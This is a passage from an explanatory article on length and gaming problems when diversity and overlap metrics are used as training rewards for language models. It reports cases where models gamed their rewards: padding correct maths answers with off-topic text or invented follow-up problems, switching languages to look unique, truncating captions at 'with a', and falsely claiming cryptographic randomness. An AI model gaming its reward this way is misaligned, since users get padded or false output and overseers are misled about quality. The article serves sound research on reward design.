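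The *measure of textual lexical diversity* (MTLD) counts how many words it takes for the type-token ratio to fall to a threshold, usually 0.72. The count starts at the beginning of the text and restarts from the next word each time the ratio reaches the threshold. The score is the average length of these segments, calculated once forwards and once backwards. Each segment's ratio excludes words from earlier segments, so MTLD also misses repeats that are far apart. If 50 different words repeat in a loop, each segment lasts about 70 words, however many times the loop runs.

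Short outputs are a bigger problem for MTLD as a reward. MTLD counts the last, unfinished segment as a fraction, based on how far the ratio has fallen towards the threshold. If an output has no repeated words, that fraction is zero, and computing the score means dividing by zero. With one repeated word, a 20-word output scores 112 and a 50-word output scores 700. A designer would at least have to cap the score, or a few responses with hardly any repeats would dominate training.

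### SAGA

Fakharzadehjahromy, Wiman and colleagues (2026), in *SAGA*, used MATTR as part of a training reward. They wanted language models to make fewer grammatical mistakes in Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian, for which there are few human judgements to train on. They used parsers instead, which are programs that analyse the grammatical structure of sentences. A model can satisfy a parser with simple, repetitive sentences, so they added MATTR with a window of 20 tokens. For a Danish or Norwegian text with at least one valid sentence, the reward is

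$$R = 0.5 + 0.5\,(0.5c + 0.3d + 0.2m)$$

where $c$ is the share of sentences that parse, $d$ measures the depth of their grammatical structure and $m$ is MATTR. Multiplying out, MATTR has a weight of 0.10. In Icelandic it has a weight of 0.20. A text without a valid sentence gets −1.

SAGA trains on this reward with *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) rather than policy gradient. DPO takes pairs of texts and makes the preferred text in each pair more probable relative to the other. To build the pairs, SAGA has the model write 8 or 16 continuations of each prompt, then uses the reward to pick a good one and a much worse one. It keeps the pair only if their rewards differ by enough. The model can therefore learn only from continuations it has already written.

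The table shows the share of outputs with at least one valid sentence, first according to the parser in the reward and then according to Stanza, which the reward did not use.

| Language | Reward parser, before | Reward parser, after | Stanza, before | Stanza, after | Native speakers preferring SAGA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Danish | 69% | 97% | 86% | 99% | 69% |
| Icelandic | 70% | 89% | 76% | 80% | 80% |
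| Norwegian | 67% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 52% |

The Danish figure of 97% is after four rounds of training, and the Stanza figure is after two. The last column excludes ties, and the Norwegian speakers judged a different model from the one in the other columns. Grammar training also reduced the share of exactly correct answers on an Icelandic reading test from 24.5% to 14.3%.

The diversity term seems to have helped. When Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues removed it from the four-round Danish training, the reward parser still accepted 98.5% of outputs, against 99.5% in the matching run with the term. But the model's perplexity on Wikipedia sentences rose from 19.8 to 32.5, meaning it predicted ordinary text less well, and the gap between the two parsers grew from 0.10 to 0.22, above the 0.20 threshold they treat as a sign of reward hacking. In a separate run with only the parser reward, MATTR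 fell from 0.903 to 0.831.

MATTR probably did this by breaking near-ties. In Danish, the two texts in a pair had to differ by at least 0.15 in reward, but MATTR can't change the reward by as much as 0.10, so a difference in variety could qualify a pair only if the texts also differed in grammar. This gives the model much less opportunity to exploit MATTR than if MATTR were the main reward.

The experiment doesn't really test whether MATTR resists length bias. In the human comparisons, SAGA's continuations averaged 13 words in Danish and 16 in Icelandic, and the untrained model's were even shorter, so most were probably shorter than the 20-token window. If the software used the plain type-token ratio for those, the reward had the usual bias towards short text. SAGA's outputs still became longer, perhaps because deeper grammatical structures take more words. Continuations this short also have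 no room to repeat a 20-word passage.

Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues also used the same reward to train Danish models with GRPO, which does use policy gradient. The reward parser's acceptance rate rose from 80% to 88.5%, but Stanza accepted no more outputs than before, and MATTR stayed at 0.899. On Icelandic, GRPO and another online method improved results on the reward parser but worsened them on Stanza. A diversity term may keep a model from becoming repetitive, but it doesn't stop the model from exploiting the rest of the reward.

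### Comparing outputs of similar length

Another way to avoid length bias is to compare only texts of about the same length. In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) had language models write five-sentence stories and then redraft them with less repetition. They kept a pair for DPO only if the second draft was better, more diverse and within five words of the first in length. They measured diversity by entropy, a score based on the model's word probabilities, or, with less computation, by the type-token ratio.

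For comparison, they implemented an earlier method that selects pairs by entropy without controlling for length. Its preferred stories were on average 50 words shorter than the rejected ones. With the five-word limit, the average difference was about one word. Four people, two of whom were involved in the study, compared stories from the resulting models. They picked the length-controlled model's stories as more diverse 52% to 73% of the time, depending on the person.

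Matching lengths removes the bias from the comparison, but it doesn't keep output length constant. The models trained on matched pairs started to write longer stories. Deshpande and colleagues suspect that long pairs were overrepresented in the training data.

They also developed a length-adjusted score for evaluation only. They grouped 800,000 generated stories by word count and recorded the distribution of diversity scores at each length. A new story is scored from 0 to 9 by its rank among stories of the same length. This method uses the actual decline in diversity scores with length in that kind of text, so it needs no theory of how vocabulary grows.

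If the ranking were used as a reward, a policy could still exploit it with outputs shorter than any recorded story. When no recorded story has the same word count as an output, the method uses the nearest recorded length. This never happened in the evaluation, but a one-word answer would be ranked against the shortest recorded stories, and its perfect type-token ratio would put it at or near the top. A designer would have to reject outputs whose length is outside the recorded range.

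### Adding a reward for length

The simplest remedy is to leave the ratio as it is and pay extra for length. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* takes this approach. For an answer of $n$ words, $D$ of them different, the reward is

$$f = \min\!\left(\frac{n}{50},\, 1\right) + \frac{D}{n} + 0.3\,[\text{punctuation}] - 0.3\,[n < 5]$$

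The square brackets equal 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise, and the total can't fall below 0.01. The table applies the formula to invented answers that all end with a full stop.

| Answer | Length term | Ratio | Punctuation and short-answer terms | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 word | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.0 | 1.02 |
| 5 words, all different | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.3 | 1.40 |
| 50 words, 40 different | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.3 | 2.10 |
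| 200 words, 120 different | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.3 | 1.90 |
| One word repeated 50 times | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 1.32 |

The length term reverses the preference for very short answers. Going from 5 words to 50 gains 0.9 for length and loses only 0.2 on the ratio. After 50 words the length term stops growing, and the ratio again favours shorter text. The highest-scoring length for ordinary prose is therefore about 50 words, whether the question is about a mild fever or the warning signs of a stroke. So much of the reward comes from length and punctuation that fifty copies of one word, in the last row, score almost as high as a proper five-word sentence.

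How strongly these differences affect a model depends on the KL penalty. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) studies models trained on 20 simple rewards, including the plain type-token ratio. It uses the standard result that, if the penalty has weight $\beta$, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's reward. The medical study started with $\beta = 0.5$. At that value, the ratio alone would raise the probability of the 5-word answer relative to the 50-word answer by a factor of about 1.5 from its level before training. The full reward would instead raise the probability of the 50-word answer relative to the 5-word answer by a factor of about 4.

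The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model for about 170 steps of four prompts each. They then compared it with the original model on 100 new prompts.

| | Original model | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average tokens per answer | 34.2 | 62.8 |
| Distinct-1 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Average sentences per answer | 2.1 | 4.6 |

Distinct-1 rose even though the answers became longer, so the model didn't raise it by writing less. But the Distinct-1 values are hard to interpret. If they are averages over single answers, they are surprisingly low, since a normal 34-token answer repeats far fewer than half its tokens. If they are for all 100 answers together, 0.55 is surprisingly high for about 6,300 tokens, since Mann's students averaged well below that over just 2,800 words.

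The published formula also doesn't match the published rewards. Its maximum is 2.3, for 50 or more different words with punctuation, but the researchers give the range as roughly 0.01 to 1.3. The maximum would be 1.3 if the length and diversity terms each had half their stated weight, or if one of them were missing. During training, the average reward was often 0.01 early on and later settled around 0.5. Under the published formula, only an empty answer would get 0.01, and the average answer in the table would get about 1.4 before training and 1.85 after. The model may therefore have trained on a different reward, so the results can't be used to judge how well the published balance of length and variety works.

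No term depends on medical accuracy, so "Chest pain after exercise can be serious." and "Chest pain after exercise is always harmless." both score 1.44, because each has seven different words and a full stop. The researchers acknowledge that long, varied answers could earn high rewards even when they are wrong. They saw no obvious loss of accuracy when they compared answers to five questions, but they did not test accuracy systematically and do not claim that the model is safe to use.

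Whether a length term should reward or penalize length depends on the bias it corrects. In other tasks the problem is too much text, so designers subtract reward for length instead. They do this for some reasoning models, and *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) does it for a model that listed too many emotion words.

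## What language models did when rewarded for variety

Distinct-n encourages a policy to stop early, but in the best-documented failures of variety rewards, language models wrote too much. This is mainly because researchers now usually use the ratio to compare several responses to the same prompt, and also require a correct or useful answer, which rules out stopping after one word.

### Penalising repetition within one text

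Older work scored single texts. Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021), in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, tried to make GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, repeat itself less. Such models easily fall into loops when a program always picks the most probable next token. The reward was

$$R = 1 - \text{share of repeated 4-grams} = \frac{\text{different 4-grams}}{\text{total 4-grams}}$$

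which is Distinct-4 for one text. GPT-2 read the start of a passage and continued it for up to 100 tokens. After each batch, a policy-gradient update made the tokens of less repetitive continuations more probable and those of more repetitive ones less probable.

Lagutin and colleagues alternated these updates with ordinary training on human text. In some runs they also used *unlikelihood training*, an earlier method that directly lowers the probability of any token that completes a repeated 4-gram. The table gives results for the smaller of their two models. Lower perplexity is better.

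| Added to ordinary training | Repeated 4-grams, always picking the most probable token | Repeated 4-grams, sampling at random from the more probable tokens | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unlikelihood training | 5.6% | 0.6% | 19.4 |
| Distinct-4 reward | 3.2% | 0.7% | 19.4 |
| Both | 0.9% | 0.7% | 19.2 |

The reward reduced looping without making the model worse at predicting text. It made no difference when the model sampled at random, because the output already had very little repetition.

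This was a favourable setting for Distinct-4. The training algorithm generated a fixed number of tokens, so the model couldn't raise its score by stopping early. At least half of the updates also pulled the model back towards human text, which probably kept it from stringing unrelated words together to avoid repeats.

### From one text to several responses

A reward that scores each text separately doesn't stop a model from giving the same text every time. People who ask a chatbot for ideas want the responses to differ. Researchers also want varied responses during training, because GRPO trains a model on differences between responses to the same prompt.

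In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, researchers at Meta and two US universities introduced a method called DARLING for this purpose. For comparison, they also tested a simpler reward that changes what the ratio counts:

$$\text{Div}(y_i) = \frac{\text{different 4-grams that appear only in response } y_i}{\text{total 4-grams in } y_i}$$

If a model gives the stock reply "I don't know what to say" three times, each copy scores 0 under the new ratio, although each would score the maximum of 1 on ordinary Distinct-4.

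Scoring a response by the share of its 4-grams that appear in no other response also changes the effect of length. Solutions to the same mathematics problem share a lot of wording because they restate the question and go through similar steps. Suppose a solution has 200 4-grams and half of them appear in no other response, for a score of 0.50. If the model adds another 200 4-grams of personal remarks, 95% of them unique, the score rises to 290/400, or about 0.73. Ordinary Distinct-4 would not rise this way, because the solution on its own repeats few 4-grams and already scores close to 1.

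A very short response can still get a perfect score if its wording is unusual enough. But for a model that has to solve the problem, shortening its reasoning is riskier than lengthening it.

### The 4-gram reward in mathematics

The DARLING researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 mathematics problems. The model wrote eight responses to each problem, and a program gave each response 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers multiplied this quality reward by the diversity score, so a response with a wrong answer received zero reward, however unusual it was.

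DARLING itself uses the same multiplication but measures diversity with a *classifier*, a model that sorts its inputs into categories. For mathematics, the classifier judges whether two responses solve the problem in different ways. A response's diversity is the share of the other responses that differ from it. If three of the eight responses use the same method and the other five use different ones, each of the three differs from five of the other seven and scores 5/7, or about 0.71.

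The table gives averages over four sets of competition problems.

| Reward | Correct on the first try | At least one correct answer in 128 tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 14.3% | 50.2% |
| Correctness only | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| Correctness × 4-gram diversity | 22.5% | 54.5% |
| Correctness × classifier diversity | 26.9% | 61.0% |

The 4-gram reward lowered first-try accuracy by 0.9 points, which could be chance because three of the four sets have only 30 problems each. Changing a scaling step in GRPO had almost no effect on the average, but it moved the score on one of these small sets by 1.6 points. On the largest set, with 675 problems, accuracy fell from 42.3% to 40.0%, which is somewhat better evidence of a loss. The classifier's advantage is more convincing because it beat training on correctness alone on all four sets.

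The researchers also read the models' responses and found that the model with the 4-gram reward often switched to a different language or commented on how difficult the problem was. In their published example of such commentary, the response gives its final answer, 8, and then continues under headings such as "Identifying Tough Parts" and "What I Learned". The added text includes a remark that using Pythagoras' theorem in more than two dimensions is "neat", speculation about extending the problem to four dimensions, and a prediction of how hard it would be in a school competition.

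The program that checks the answer ignores these remarks, so they can't reduce the quality reward. They raise the 4-gram score because other responses are unlikely to contain them. The model can also exploit the score by switching languages, which makes even the routine steps of a solution unique if the other responses are in English.

### Different words, same meaning

The DARLING researchers also trained two chatbots, versions of Meta's Llama with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 10,000 prompts from real users. These prompts had no correct answers to check, so the researchers scored quality with a *reward model*, a model that predicts which responses people would prefer. To measure diversity after training, they again used a classifier to count the responses to each prompt that differed in meaning, and they also calculated Distinct-4 scaled by length.

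| Model | Training | Responses different in meaning | Distinct-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion | None | 5.28 | 93.9% |
| 8 billion | Ordinary GRPO | 2.08 | 92.8% |
| 8 billion | 4-gram reward | 3.59 | 95.6% |
| 8 billion | DARLING | 5.49 | 96.0% |
| 70 billion | None | 2.95 | 91.7% |
| 70 billion | Ordinary GRPO | 2.31 | 94.6% |
| 70 billion | DARLING | 4.26 | 95.3% |

Ordinary GRPO cut the smaller model's variety of meaning by about 60%, but Distinct-4 fell by only about one point. In the larger model, Distinct-4 rose while variety of meaning fell. The 4-gram reward raised Distinct-4 above its level before training, yet the model gave about a third fewer responses that differed in meaning. A designer who tracked only Distinct-4 would have concluded that training made this model more varied.

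The researchers describe Distinct-4 as an average scaled by length. If they averaged it over single responses, it can't detect repetition between responses. Pooling the responses would expose exact copies but still miss many paraphrases. For instance, before DARLING training, the larger model named the quokka four times in slightly different sentences when asked for a random animal.

The count of different meanings is a biased test of DARLING because the researchers trained the classifiers in the reward and the test on the same human judgements. It favours DARLING much as Distinct-4 favours the 4-gram reward. The reward's classifier also matched human judgements on only 78% of new examples. The mathematics classifier reached 89%, but the researchers measured that against labels from another language model. DARLING's gains in mathematics are better evidence because they depend on correct answers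 instead of a classifier's output.

DARLING also seemed to improve quality. On one test, its responses beat those of a reference model 55.2% of the time, against 48.7% for ordinary GRPO and 53.8% for the 4-gram reward. But both diversity methods also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences between responses. Ordinary GRPO without that division reached 52.6%, so more than half of DARLING's apparent gain came from this change. Adding the division back to DARLING also reduced variety, from 5.49 responses with different meanings to 3.35.

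Some of DARLING's own examples look like a mild form of padding. When the researchers asked the larger model four times to pick a number between 1 and 100, it chose 53 every time before training. After training, it chose 53, 73, 67 and 53, and added explanations. Several included the almost certainly false claim that the number came from a cryptographically strong random number generator. Another prompt asked for a single shop and said that no reasoning was needed, but the trained model justified each suggestion at length.

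The researchers see the varied explanations as a benefit. But these explanations also help two responses with the same choice count as different, so the diversity reward could encourage explanations even when the user doesn't want them. The reward model may have encouraged them too, and the examples aren't enough to separate the two effects.

### DIVER and the growth in length

Hu and colleagues used two rule-based measures of variety in DIVER, one for formulas and one for wording. The formula measure compares strings of characters, so writing $1+x$ where other responses have $x+1$ would count as new. The wording measure is 1 minus BLEU, averaged over the other responses in the group.

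BLEU is based on the share of one text's n-grams that also appear in another, with a deduction if the first text is shorter, so a response can look different just because of its length. Suppose the other responses are all identical. A response that copies only the first half of that text has a BLEU of about 0.37, so its diversity is 0.63. One that copies all of it and adds an equal amount of new text has a BLEU of about 0.5 and a diversity of 0.5. With three times as much new text as copied text, the diversity rises to about 0.75. The model can raise its diversity score by cutting text or adding it, but cutting risks losing the correct answer.

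Hu and colleagues compared four ways of giving the diversity bonus: to correct answers only, to wrong answers only, to all answers, and to all answers with a length penalty. When wrong answers received the bonus without a length penalty, responses became much longer and test accuracy fell sharply. The penalty limited the growth in length, but accuracy stayed poor. Hu and colleagues don't name the diversity measure they used in this test, so the extra length could have come from new wording or new formulas.

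GRPO's scaling probably explains some of the damage in the main experiments, where the bonus was worth at most 0.065 and a correct answer earned 1. On a hard problem, all eight responses may be wrong. A small bonus then counts as much as a large one, as it does when all eight are right, and the model learns to write the most unusual wrong answer. A length penalty can't prevent this, because an answer can be wrong in an unusual way at any length. If only correct answers earn the bonus, all eight wrong responses get 0 and the group has no effect on training.

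With that restriction, models trained with DIVER scored higher on average than those trained with a version of GRPO without the bonus. On six sets of mathematics problems, average accuracy was 42.3% with the wording measure and 43.0% with the formula measure, compared with 40.7% without the bonus. On three tests of science and general knowledge, the averages were 58.4% with the wording measure and 56.5% with the formula measure, compared with 55.2%.

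A reward for different wording helped in DIVER, whereas DARLING's 4-gram reward did not raise first-try accuracy. This may be partly because the two studies weighted diversity differently. When DARLING multiplied correctness by 4-gram diversity, a correct answer could receive anything from 0 to 1, while in DIVER a correct answer always receives at least 1. But the studies also used different models and training problems, so they don't isolate the effect of the weight.

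It is also unclear whether DIVER works by making responses more diverse. After training, its responses scored lower on both of its own measures than those of the version without the bonus:

| Method | Wording diversity | Formula diversity | First-try accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO without the bonus | 0.81 | 0.58 | 40.7% |
| DIVER | 0.70 | 0.48 | 43.1% |

Hu and colleagues use these figures to argue that their measures track meaning, because comparing the responses' numerical representations ranks the methods in the same order. But the more diverse model was also less accurate. Hu and colleagues found that the model without the bonus became increasingly random late in training, so some of its diversity may have come from different mistakes. Giving the bonus only for correct answers could have steered DIVER towards useful differences while lowering its overall diversity.

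Limiting the diversity measure to the first 200, 500 or 1,000 tokens of each response lowered accuracy, perhaps because the different methods become apparent only later in a solution. Responses typically ran to 1,600–1,800 tokens, so these limits would have removed any reward for text added at the end.

### A correct answer followed by irrelevant text

A model can still pad its responses when only correct answers are rewarded, and Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, found that measuring meaning instead of wording doesn't prevent this. Their method, DQO, compares *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each response. They trained a model on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct final answer and another for diversity.

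The model learned to answer correctly and then write about something else. In a problem about how many coins Gretchen has, the response works out the correct total, 110, then poses and starts to solve a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of five. The checker still finds the right answer to the first question, but the second question changes the embedding. Another response can move its embedding elsewhere by adding a different topic. An embedding may be harder to exploit with synonyms than a 4-gram score, but changing the subject does alter the meaning of the response.

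Chen and colleagues then multiplied the diversity term by the similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the response, hoping that only relevant responses would earn the reward. The model got around this by adding irrelevant text that resembled the prompt. One prompt was a question about how many hours Bobby's lunches and breaks add up to over five days. The response gave the correct answer, 5, then added a made-up problem about how long Bobby has to walk his dog. The new problem used the same name and a similar style, so the similarity check did little to prevent this.

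Chen and colleagues report that the irrelevant text did not occur when they replaced the answer checker with a reward model that scores the whole response. With this reward, DQO solved 76.3% of the problems on the first try and 91.2% within ten tries, compared with 76.8% and 87.9% for training without a diversity term. The disadvantage is that a designer has to rely on the reward model's scores, which are less certain than a direct check of the answer. Cutting off each response at its final answer would be simpler, but the language model could then put the irrelevant text before the answer.

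### Rewarding whole sets of responses

Most of the measures above score each response by its average difference from the others. That average can be high even when a set contains only two ideas. Suppose four responses form two pairs of copies, with no similarity between the pairs. Four of the six comparisons have a distance of 1 and two have a distance of 0, so the average is 0.67. If all four responses are different but every pair has a similarity of 0.35, the average distance is 0.65. The set with two ideas scores slightly higher, much as the playlist reward in the 2018 study could favour two alternating artists.

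Chen and colleagues avoid this by scoring the set as a whole. They put the similarities between $k$ responses into a table, or matrix, $L$, and calculate

$$\log \det(L + I)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which adds 1 to each entry on the diagonal. The determinant of $L$ alone is the squared volume of the shape that the embeddings span. Two copies point in the same direction, so the shape is flat and has no volume. In the example, the set with two pairs of copies scores $\log 9$, or 2.20, and the set with four different responses scores about 2.62.

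They compared the two approaches by asking models to recommend a city 100 times:

| Training | Recommendations |
| --- | --- |
| No diversity term | Tokyo 97, New York 3 |
| Average distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 |
| Determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7 and seven other cities once each |

The determinant produced the most variety, although two cities still made up two-thirds of its recommendations.

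Adding the identity matrix limits how strongly the score penalizes similarity. For two responses, replacing a copy with something completely different raises the score by 0.29. Adding only 0.1 to each diagonal entry increases that gain to 1.75, about six times as much. On a set of general instructions, this stronger reward for variety raised Distinct-4 from 0.69 to 0.96 but cut the quality score from 6.56 to 3.44. A high Distinct-4 did not indicate usefulness on GSM8K either. A rival method that gives larger rewards for improbable responses had a Distinct-4 of 0.86, twice DQO's 0.42, but solved only 80.4% of the problems within ten tries.

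The irrelevant additions occurred under the determinant too, so scoring a set doesn't stop padding. A whole-set score can also reward wrong answers. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, multiply the average reward of a set by its diversity:

$$f = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i\right) \times d$$

Four correct but similar responses with a diversity of 0.5 score $1 \times 0.5$, or 0.5. If an unusual wrong response replaces one of them and raises the diversity to 0.8, the set scores $0.75 \times 0.8$, or 0.6. Every response in a set gets the same training signal, so the wrong one benefits too. Hamid and colleagues intend this, because an unsuccessful attempt may lead the policy to a strategy that works later. DQO instead credits each response with its own contribution to the set's diversity. Doing the same here would reduce noise but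 leave the average effect unchanged, because the wrong response raises the set's score.

Hamid and colleagues report higher success rates and more varied strategies, but two of their three test environments are simulations where an agent moves around a grid. An episode in these environments normally ends when the agent succeeds, so the agent has little opportunity to add irrelevant actions afterwards. The results therefore don't show how the objective would handle the padding seen in mathematics answers.

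In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) object to multiplying reward by diversity at all, arguing that it can rank a varied policy with poor results above a repetitive one with good results. Suppose a problem has two correct methods and one wrong one, and a response's diversity is the chance that another response uses a different method.

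| Policy | Accuracy | Average of correctness × diversity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First correct method 95% of the time, second 5% | 100% | 0.10 |
| Each of the three methods a third of the time | 67% | 0.44 |
| Each correct method half of the time | 100% | 0.50 |

The highest-scoring policy is the one a designer would want, but a policy that is always right scores far below one that is wrong a third of the time. This matters if training stops early or the model can't learn the second method well. DIVER's smaller bonus ranks the always-right policy above the one that is wrong a third of the time, with average rewards of about 1.01 and 0.71 before GRPO's scaling.

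GX-Chen and colleagues propose replacing the diversity score with several reward functions, each representing something the user might want. Their objective finds the highest score in a set of responses under each function, then averages those scores. For example, half of the people who ask for a story might want a funny one and half a sad one. If a model writes two funny stories, it satisfies half of the users. If it picks funny or sad at random for each story, at least one story suits a given user 75% of the time. Variety raises the average because the user's preference is uncertain, and irrelevant text doesn't raise it unless one of the reward functions scores such text highly.

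However, the designer has to supply those functions. A mathematics problem with one checkable answer provides only one function, so always giving the same correct solution is among the best policies. The approach suits open-ended requests better than problems where variety is meant to help the model find the answer.

### What each safeguard leaves open

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What remains possible |
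| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplying diversity by quality | A large bonus for a poor response | Padding that the quality score ignores; favouring variety over accuracy |
| Paying a bonus only for correct answers | Rewarding unusual mistakes | Padding a correct answer |
| Capping the bonus | Unlimited gains from padding | Padding until the score reaches the cap |
| Penalising length | Very long responses | Unusual mistakes of normal length |
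| Scoring meaning | Small changes of wording | Changing the subject after the answer |
| Scoring the quality of the whole response | Obviously irrelevant text | Anything the reward model overrates |
| Scoring the diversity of the whole set | Sets with only two or three ideas | Padding and, in some versions, unusual mistakes |

When the quality reward is only 0 or 1, multiplying it by diversity also gives wrong answers no reward. But it gives no reward to a correct answer that resembles all the others either, whereas adding a diversity bonus leaves that answer's full reward in place. On chatbot prompts, where quality is a matter of degree, the DARLING researchers found that adding the two scores worked almost as well as multiplying them. Adding produced 5.23 responses with different meanings, against 5.49 for multiplying, and won 53.2% of comparisons, against 55.2%.

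A cap can limit padding. In the earlier example, a solution with 200 4-grams scored 0.50, and adding text that was 95% unique raised the score. With DIVER's cap of 0.65, the model would need only 100 more 4-grams to reach the maximum and would gain nothing from writing more. But a cap that is too low removes the incentive for variety, because most responses already exceed it and get the same bonus, which cancels out in GRPO. DIVER's responses had an average wording diversity of 0.70 in testing, so if training responses were similar, many would have reached the cap on that measure.

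The evidence favours combining a small, capped bonus for correct answers with a quality score that covers the whole response, but none of these studies tested it. Limiting the bonus to correct answers had the clearest effect in Hu and colleagues' comparison. Chen and colleagues found that only replacing the answer checker stopped the irrelevant text.

A designer can also encourage variety without putting it in the reward. In a preliminary experiment, Hu and colleagues generated 16 responses to each problem and trained one model on the eight most diverse and another on the eight least diverse. Both models earned rewards only for correct answers. The model trained on the more diverse responses scored 1.8 points higher on mathematics and 2.6 points higher on the other tests. Padding could still help a correct answer get selected, but it wouldn't increase that answer's reward. The experiment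 didn't include a model trained on unfiltered responses, so the gap could come as much from similar responses hurting performance as from diverse ones improving it.

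## Length faults in other metrics used as rewards

Metrics that don't measure variety can also cause length problems when used as rewards. Researchers in translation, captioning and summarisation discovered this early because they were already training models on their evaluation scores by 2016 and 2017. Depending on the metric's formula, the model may write too little, write too much or stop mid-sentence.

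### BLEU and GLEU

Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002 to score machine translations against a human translation, called the reference. BLEU starts from *precision*, the share of the output's n-grams that also appear in the reference. Precision divides by the length of the output, so it favours short texts, much as Distinct-n does. A system could translate only the few words it was sure of and get a perfect score. BLEU therefore includes a *brevity penalty*:

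$$\text{BLEU} = \min\!\left(1,\, e^{\,1 - r/c}\right) \times (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $c$ is the output length, $r$ is the reference length, and $p_n$ is the precision for n-grams of length $n$. The penalty is why copying only half of a text scored 0.37 in the earlier DIVER example.

BLEU works well enough on a whole test set, where researchers add up the matches and lengths of all the sentences before applying the formula, but it is a poor score for one sentence. Suppose a ten-word translation is correct except for its fourth and eighth words. It has no correct run of four words, so $p_4$ is 0 and the whole score is 0. Gibberish also scores 0, so a policy can't learn from this reward that the translation is better.

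For this reason, the researchers behind *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) trained on a substitute they called GLEU. They count all n-grams of one to four words together and take the smaller of precision and *recall*, the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the output. If $m$ n-grams match, then

$$\text{GLEU} = \min\!\left(\frac{m}{N_{\text{out}}},\, \frac{m}{N_{\text{ref}}}\right) = \frac{m}{\max(N_{\text{out}},\, N_{\text{ref}})}$$

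where $N_{\text{out}}$ and $N_{\text{ref}}$ are the numbers of n-grams in the output and the reference. The table applies this to a ten-word reference, which has 34 n-grams.

| Output | N-grams | Matches | Precision | Recall | GLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First five words of the reference | 14 | 14 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Ten words, with the fourth and eighth wrong | 34 | 15 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
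| The whole reference plus ten wrong words | 74 | 34 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

The divisor never falls below the reference's count, so leaving words out can't raise the score. A designer could protect Distinct-1 in a similar way by dividing by the output's length or a target length, whichever is larger. With a target of 30 songs, a list of three songs by three artists would score 0.10 instead of 1. Stopping early would no longer raise the score, though repeats wouldn't lower it until the list passed 30 songs.

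Google's results suggest that the system learned sensible lengths from training with GLEU. A translation program that looks for the most probable sentence tends to choose short ones, because every extra word lowers the total probability. The researchers corrected for this with a length adjustment and a bonus for covering the whole source sentence. On English–French development data, the two corrections raised BLEU from 30.3 to 31.4 before reinforcement learning, but only from 32.0 to 32.2 after it. The researchers attribute the smaller gain to the model having already learned not to translate too little or too much.

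Although the reward handled length soundly, human ratings did not improve. For a combination of eight models, reinforcement learning raised BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16, while the average human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44 on a scale of 0 to 6. The ratings covered only 500 sentences and the BLEU gain was small, so the ratings could have missed a slight improvement. Still, the researchers doubted the method enough to leave it out of their later experiments on Google's own data.

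A different metric, also called GLEU, did better. *Grammatical Error Correction with Neural Reinforcement Learning* (2017) used it as a reward for correcting learners' sentences. This GLEU keeps BLEU's brevity penalty and also takes the uncorrected sentence into account. The model trained with it scored higher on both GLEU and human ratings than the same kind of model with ordinary training.

### Captions that stopped at "with a"

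A brevity penalty can't detect every bad ending. In *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) trained models to describe photographs, with the metric CIDEr as the reward. CIDEr compares a caption's n-grams with those of several human captions, giving more weight to n-grams that are rare across the collection. The version they used, CIDEr-D, has safeguards against gaming, including a penalty for captions of the wrong length.

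At first, most of the improvement in the CIDEr score came from ending captions with fragments such as "with a" and "and a". The researchers had left the end-of-sentence marker out of the words that CIDEr compares. Many human captions contain "with a", so adding it to a finished description can earn a few extra matches. Adding the noun that should follow is riskier because the model may name the wrong object. If the model stops just before the noun, it keeps the matches and avoids that risk, much as a playlist policy trained on Distinct-1 can stop before it repeats an artist. The length penalty probably didn't help because two extra words hardly change a caption's length.

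Rennie and colleagues solved the problem by counting the end marker as a word. A caption that stops at "with a" then ends in the pair "a" plus end marker, which almost no human caption contains, while a caption that stops after "surfboard" may match a human ending.

The end marker also has to share in the reward for the caption. If the first end marker gets no reward, the policy isn't trained to stop, and its captions run on. If words after that marker get a reward, training reinforces text that the finished system would discard. An implementation error can therefore produce captions of the wrong length even when the metric is fine.

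The choice of metric also mattered. Training one of the models on CIDEr raised its CIDEr score from 90.9 to 106.3 and improved the three other metrics tested. Training it on METEOR, which gives recall more weight than precision, raised METEOR from 24.1 to 25.9 but lowered CIDEr to 80.5 and BLEU from 28.6 to 25.3. Recall favours longer captions, so length may partly explain these results.

### ROUGE and unfinished summaries

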